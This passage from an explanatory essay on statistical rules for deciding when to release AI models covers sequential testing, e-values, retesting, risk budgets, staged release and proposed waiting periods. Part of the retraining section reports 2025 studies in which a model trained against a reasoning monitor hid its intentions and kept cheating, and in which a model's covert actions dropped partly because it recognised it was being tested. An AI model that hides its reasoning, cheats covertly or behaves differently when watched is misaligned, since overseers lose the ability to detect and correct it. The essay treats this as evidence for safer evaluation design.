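With a = 1, the developer should deploy at all three thresholds, so the choice among them hardly matters. With a = 0.5, it should hold at all three, and deploying becomes better only if it ignores about 1% of the probability.

Philosophers have defended this approach as a response to puzzles such as the St Petersburg game. Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that no practical activity demands infinite precision, so a rational person may ignore outcomes whose probability is below some small threshold. Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that people who maximise expected utility can needlessly end up poor or close to death by pursuing prizes they will almost certainly never win. He would treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at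 stake.

Petra Kosonen objects that people who ignore small probabilities can lose money for no benefit. Suppose a developer ignores probabilities below one in a million and plans to release a model if a coin lands heads. Releasing it would have a 1.5 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. Before the toss, the overall chance is 0.75 in a million, so the developer ignores it and pays to prepare the release. If the coin lands heads, the chance rises to 1.5 in a million and the developer pays again to cancel. Whichever way the coin lands, the model isn't released, so the developer would have saved money by deciding not to release it from the start.

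Hayden Wilkinson argues that refusing to let tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes dominate a decision has its own drawbacks. People who refuse must either reject trade-offs that each seem attractive or let minute differences in probability matter absurdly much. Their choices may also depend on distant events that they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. These drawbacks are real, but letting the least credible possibilities determine every decision seems worse for a developer that has to act.

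The dispute over ignoring tiny probabilities may matter less for AI than for the puzzles that inspired it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the larger a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Critics compare this to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger extracts money with an almost certainly false promise of an enormous reward. The paper replies that the probabilities people assign to AI disasters are far from tiny. Safety arguments can also be flawed, so a developer that ignores probabilities below one in a billion could rarely be sure that a risk from its own model was that small.

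## Retraining, retesting and releasing in stages

The calculations so far assume one evaluation of fixed length, followed by one decision. In practice a developer can keep testing until the evidence is clear, retrain a model that fails, test it again and release it gradually. These steps affect how much evidence of safety a pass provides, and small risks add up over many releases.

### Deciding after each trial

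In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) described the *sequential probability ratio test*, which manufacturers used for quality control. The tester updates a likelihood ratio after every trial and stops to make a decision once the ratio is high or low enough.

To use it, a developer chooses a harm rate that counts as safe and a higher one that counts as dangerous. It also chooses two error rates: a, the chance of retraining a safe model, and b, the chance of deploying a dangerous one. A high likelihood ratio is evidence of danger, as before. After each trial, the developer acts as follows:

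- If the ratio is at least (1 − b)/a, retrain the model.
- If the ratio is at most b/(1 − a), deploy it.
- Otherwise, hold the model and run another trial.

The lower boundary works because every series of results that leads to deployment is at most b/(1 − a) times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one. If the developer deploys safe models with probability 1 − a, it deploys dangerous ones with probability at most b. The same reasoning gives the upper boundary. The actual error rates differ slightly from a and b because the ratio usually passes a boundary without exactly equalling it.

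Suppose the safe harm rate is 1%, the dangerous rate is 5%, a is 5% and b is 10%. Each harmful trial multiplies the ratio by 5, and each harmless trial multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The developer retrains when the ratio reaches 18 and deploys when it falls to about 0.105.

| Failures so far | Retrain if they occur within | Deploy if trials reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 55 |
| 1 | Never | 95 |
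| 2 | 9 trials | 135 |
| 3 | 49 trials | 175 |
| 4 | 90 trials | 215 |

According to the tables in *Characteristic Qualities of Sequential Tests of the Binomial Distribution*, this test takes 81 trials on average if the model is safe and 58 if it is dangerous. A fixed-length evaluation needs 132 trials for the same error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer trials on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

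*agent-risk* (2026), a study of how to approve changes to AI agents, gives a similar limit. Suppose a sequential test approves a model with harm rate q at least 1 − β of the time, and any model with a harm rate above q* at most α of the time. If the model's harm rate is q, the average number of trials is at least:

kl(1 − β, α) / kl(q, q*)

Here kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln[(1 − x)/(1 − y)], which measures how far apart two probabilities are. In the example, the limit is 1.99/0.0247, or about 81 trials, so a better stopping rule would gain almost nothing.

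However, if the true harm rate is about 2.5%, between the two hypotheses, the average rises to 98 trials, and some runs last much longer. A developer with a limited budget has to set a maximum number of trials and decide beforehand what to do if the test reaches it without an answer. Holding back the model is the natural choice.

Rare behaviour is also as hard to find as it is with a fixed evaluation. If both harm rates were a hundred times lower, the developer would need about 5,600 clean trials instead of 55.

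Informal stopping rules can be worse, because a developer may stop before a rare event has had a chance to occur. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes software that stops an evaluation once its estimate is precise enough. If a model seems to succeed at a task less than 1% of the time, the software by default multiplies the width of its uncertainty interval by five, which delays stopping. The delay is sensible when testing for dangerous abilities, because a single success shows that the model has the ability.

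### Retesting until a model passes

Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing an evaluation, and the developer repeats the evaluation after each failure and deploys at the first pass. If the attempts are independent, the model has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts (1 − 0.95^10) and a 92% chance within 50. A cut-off that looks strict for one evaluation gives almost no protection if the developer can keep repeating it.

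The repeated trials would be useful if the developer counted all of them. Suppose each attempt consists of 59 trials and a model passes only if it causes no harm in any of them. A model with a harm rate of 5% passes about 5% of the time, and one with a harm rate of 1% passes 55% of the time. Ten attempts make 590 trials, in which the first model causes harm about 30 times on average and the second about six times.

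| Rule for ten attempts | Deploys a model with a 5% harm rate | Deploys a model with a 1% harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy if any attempt is clean | About 40% | Over 99.9% |
| Deploy if there are at most 15 failures in total | Under 0.5% | Over 99.9% |

Both rules use the same trials and let through nearly all the safer models. The first lets through far more of the dangerous ones because it ignores every failure outside the clean attempt. Karlin and Rubin's theorem implies that, with the losses in the running example, some cut-off on the total number of failures dominates any such rule. A developer should therefore keep every result and either fix the number of attempts in advance or use a method that allows for stopping early.

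### Retraining against the test

Retraining complicates this advice because it produces a different model with its own harm rate. The old version's failures are no longer direct evidence about the new one, so pooling the trials of both versions would be unfair to a developer that had fixed the problem. But ignoring the old failures would be just as misleading if retraining had only taught the model to pass the tests.

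Suppose retraining has a 50% chance of removing the danger, and a model that has become safe passes the evaluation 95% of the time. If a model that is still dangerous passes 5% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of danger from 50% to 5%. But if the developer trained on the same kinds of prompts the evaluation uses, a model that is still dangerous might pass 80% of the time. A pass would then lower the probability only to 46%.

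Two experiments from 2025 show how this can happen. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, OpenAI researchers used one model to read another's written reasoning and detect cheating on programming tasks. The monitor worked well until they trained the model against it by penalising the reasoning it flagged. The model then learned to hide its intentions and often continued to cheat.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, had a more encouraging result. Training reduced the rate of covert actions by the model o3 from 13% to 0.4%, even on tests that differed from the training tasks. However, the trained model often recognised that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

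A developer can protect its evidence by keeping some evaluations out of training, preferably ones that test for the danger in a different way. This protection weakens with repeated use. If the developer trains ten versions, checks each on the reserved evaluation and releases whichever passes, it is again retesting until something passes. If all ten versions are dangerous and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, even though the developer never trained on the reserved prompts.

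### Evidence that allows early stopping

The usual measure of evidence in a statistical test is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis is true. It is calculated as if the tester had fixed the number of trials in advance. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that a tester who checks the p-value after every trial and can continue indefinitely is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

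An *e-value* avoids this problem. It is a number calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The imaginary bets behind E-certificates were e-values. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would push the average above 1. When winnings are carried forward through a series of bets, the chance of *ever* reaching 20 is still at most 1 in 20.

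Suppose a developer bets $1 against the hypothesis that a model's harm rate is at least 5%. Each harmless trial multiplies the stake by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each failure divides it by 5. The stake reaches $20 after 73 harmless trials in a row. An ordinary fixed-length test needs only 59, so being able to stop at any time requires 14 more trials here. Each failure adds about 39 harmless trials to the number needed. The developer can pause, look at the results and resume as often as it likes, as long as it doesn't reset the stake to $1.

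A bolder bet would multiply the stake by 1/0.95 after each harmless trial and reach $20 after 59 trials, but a single failure would permanently reduce the stake to zero. Both bets limit the chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model to 5%, but the choice between them affects how quickly a safe model passes.

Zhou and colleagues use e-values for audits in which the auditor chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. The auditor may find a *failure mode*, a large enough group of inputs on which the system does worse than a set standard. Otherwise, the system passes or the result is inconclusive. These three outcomes correspond to retraining, deploying and holding the system for more tests.

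A pass is harder to justify than a failure. Passing the system means rejecting the auditor's claim that its search will find a failure mode within a chosen budget of observations. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reliably reject this claim before the budget runs out. Even then, a pass shows only that this search did not find a failure mode within the budget. We can conclude that the system has none only if the search would eventually find a failure mode whenever one existed.

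In their simulations based on difficult science questions, an auditor that knew where the weakness was could detect it with 15 to 25 observations, while auditors with weaker strategies often passed flawed systems. In both main experiments, a failure mode had to cover at least 5% of inputs. Catastrophic behaviour could be thousands of times rarer, and a small audit would then probably miss it, however well it handled early stopping.

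### Changing the threshold after seeing the results

A developer may also want to change its standard of evidence after an evaluation, perhaps because it has learned that a failure would be more harmful than it thought. Standard tests don't allow this. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an epidemiologist who reports an error rate of 1% when the p-value is 0.01 and 5% when it is 0.05. If she would have reported any p-value up to 0.10 as her error rate, her true error rate is 10%.

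E-values allow the error rate to be chosen after seeing the data, but they limit the expected loss rather than the probability of error. Let L be the loss from deploying a dangerous model, measured in units of the loss from holding it back. The developer deploys only if the e-value against danger is at least L. The loss from a wrong deployment then never exceeds the e-value, which averages at most 1 if the model is dangerous. The expected loss from wrongly deploying is therefore at most 1, even if L depends on the data.

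For example, suppose a developer expects L to be 20 and the evaluation gives an e-value of 200. If L then proves to be 150, the developer can still deploy. If L proves to be 1,000, it has to hold the model back or continue testing. Under a conventional 5% test, a strong pass and a marginal one give the same guarantee, so the developer could not use the extra evidence in this way.

Chugg and colleagues prove that every admissible rule of this kind uses an e-value, and that the theory reduces to Neyman and Pearson's when the error rate is fixed in advance. They also find that the admissible rules involve some randomisation unless the tester forbids it, a difficulty that also arises with minimax regret. Bayesian methods handle a change in the loss without a special rule, but they need a prior.

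The guarantee holds for a developer that learns the loss late, but not for one that picks its estimate to justify a release. Suppose the true loss is 1,000, but the developer is willing to lower its estimate to as little as 20. A dangerous model could then reach the effective threshold with probability 1/20, and the expected loss could be 50 instead of 1. An outside body could prevent this by setting L or by requiring evidence for any change to it.

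As with a ceiling on losses, revising L upwards takes few extra trials if the danger is common enough to find. If the loss is unbounded, no e-value is high enough, so the developer has to hold.

### How risk adds up over many releases

A developer that makes many release decisions takes on more total risk, even if each decision is careful. If each release has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, after 100 releases and 63% after 1,000.

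The releases may not be independent. If one shared flaw accounted for all the risk, the total risk for 100 releases could be as low as 0.1%, because either all would be dangerous or none would. The total risk can never exceed the sum of the individual risks, here 10%. A developer can therefore keep the total risk within an allowance by keeping the sum within that allowance, without knowing how the risks are related.

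Suppose the allowance for all releases together is 1 in 1,000. The developer could divide it equally among a planned number of releases, or divide it so that some always remains for later releases. For instance, it could give each release half of what remains, or give release k a share of 1/[k(k + 1)] of the total. The shares under this second method are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and add up to 1.

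| Release | Equal shares of 100 | Half of what remains | Share of 1/[k(k + 1)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10th | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 110,000 |
| 100th | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10^33 | 1 in 10 million |

Equal shares fail if the developer makes more releases than it planned. The other two methods work for any number of releases, but they leave the least for later models, which will probably be the most capable and the hardest to prove safe. Halving becomes unworkable in practice after a few dozen releases. A developer could instead save most of the allowance for the releases with the largest expected benefits, and skip minor updates that would use it up for little gain.

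Renewing the allowance each year is easier to administer, but the total allowance then grows without limit. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, a catastrophe becomes more likely than not after about 700 years. A good record is also weak evidence that the risk is under control. By the rule of three, 100 releases without a catastrophe show only that the risk per release is below about 3%.

### Releasing to some users first

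Manski's case for treating only part of a population, that it limits regret and produces evidence, also applies to releasing a model in stages.

Suppose releasing a dangerous model to everyone would cause a loss of 100, and harm is proportional to the number of users. A release to 1% of users would cause a loss of 1. If this stage has a 90% chance of revealing the danger before the developer releases the model more widely, the expected loss is 1 + 0.1 × 99, or 10.9, instead of 100. If the model is safe, the only loss is a delay for the other 99% of users.

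The argument fails when a single exposure can cause the whole loss. Suppose there are a million potential users, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with a dangerous model. Releasing such a model to 1% of them has a 9.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Because a dangerous model would get through this stage without one 90.5% of the time, an uneventful first stage barely changes the odds that the model is dangerous. If the developer then releases the model to everyone, the overall probability of catastrophe is over 99.99%, the same as if it had skipped the first stage.

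Staged release can still work if minor incidents give warning. Suppose a dangerous model causes 100 minor incidents for every catastrophe, and the developer withdraws it at the first minor incident. The catastrophe comes first only 1 time in 101, so the probability of catastrophe falls from near certainty to about 1%. This works only if the developer notices the incident, understands it and can still withdraw the model, which is impossible once users have downloaded it or thieves have copied it.

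A developer planning a staged release should ask which smaller failures would precede a catastrophe, and how many of them it could expect in the first stage. If it can't name any, releasing to fewer people first postpones most of the risk without reducing it.

### The value of waiting

A developer that can't undo a release may gain by postponing it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and releasing it would bring benefits of 10 if it is safe and cause a loss of 50 if it is dangerous. Waiting reduces the benefits from 10 to 9.5.

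| Situation | Expected gain from deploying now | Expected gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Release is permanent, and waiting reveals the truth | 4 | 8.55 |
| Release is permanent, and waiting reveals nothing | 4 | 3.55 |
| Developer can withdraw a dangerous model after a loss of 2, and waiting reveals the truth | 8.8 | 8.55 |

In the first row, deploying now is better than never deploying, which gains 0, but waiting is better still because it lets the developer avoid the dangerous model. Economists call this advantage *option value*. It disappears if the developer learns nothing while it waits, or if it can correct a mistake with little loss.

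The table assumes that waiting reveals either everything or nothing. If waiting missed one dangerous model in 1,000, a loss of 50 would hardly change the expected gain from waiting, but a loss of 5 million would lower it to about −490. Waiting therefore doesn't solve the problem of unbounded losses unless the chance of missing a danger falls fast enough as its severity rises.

Two economic models of AI adoption reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about learning. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns about the risk of disaster over time, and that some industries can't easily abandon the technology if disaster strikes. The best policy is then to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is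 a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a disaster would destroy more.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans assumes instead that people discover harms by using AI. Delaying adoption then also delays discovery, which generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it. Each assumption is reasonable for some dangers. A developer can test whether a model can design weapons without releasing it, but may learn about gradual effects on users only from real use. Acemoglu and Lensman's model is the better guide for dangers that are both irreversible and visible in tests.

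### A 60- to 90-day wait

Amodei's November 2026 essay proposes a wait at a different point, before a developer uses a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it substantially. It would restrict AI research inside the company but would not itself delay public release. Its purpose is to stop AI models from building ever better successors faster than people can check them.

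Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory. The delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

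Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that slower progress would give risk prevention time to keep up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the proposed waits would provide little time. By their calculation, a 60-day wait before each new model is used in research would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. They contrast these delays with the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might bring.

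Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both analyses use models from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. He supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, along with an international agreement to slow development.

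Häggström (2026) objects more strongly in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If six more generations of models led to a loss of human control, a 14-day wait for each would delay that loss by only 84 days. Häggström argues that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whether or not its rivals do the same.

These estimates measure how long a wait postpones dangerous models, but the value of a wait also depends on what the developer learns or repairs during it. Lifland calculates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, yet the company reports that the delay led to thousands of security repairs. That number doesn't show how much safer the company became, since most of the problems may have been minor.

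A fixed number of days is easy for outsiders to check, which is an advantage in a law, but it may not reflect the evidence about the model. Under a sequential test, a developer with a clearly safe model could stop early, and one with ambiguous results would have to continue. The agency's power to extend the wait could add some of this flexibility if the law tied extensions to evaluation results. A developer should also decide before the wait begins which results would make it hold the model for longer. Otherwise it could wait out the period, learn nothing and proceed as planned.
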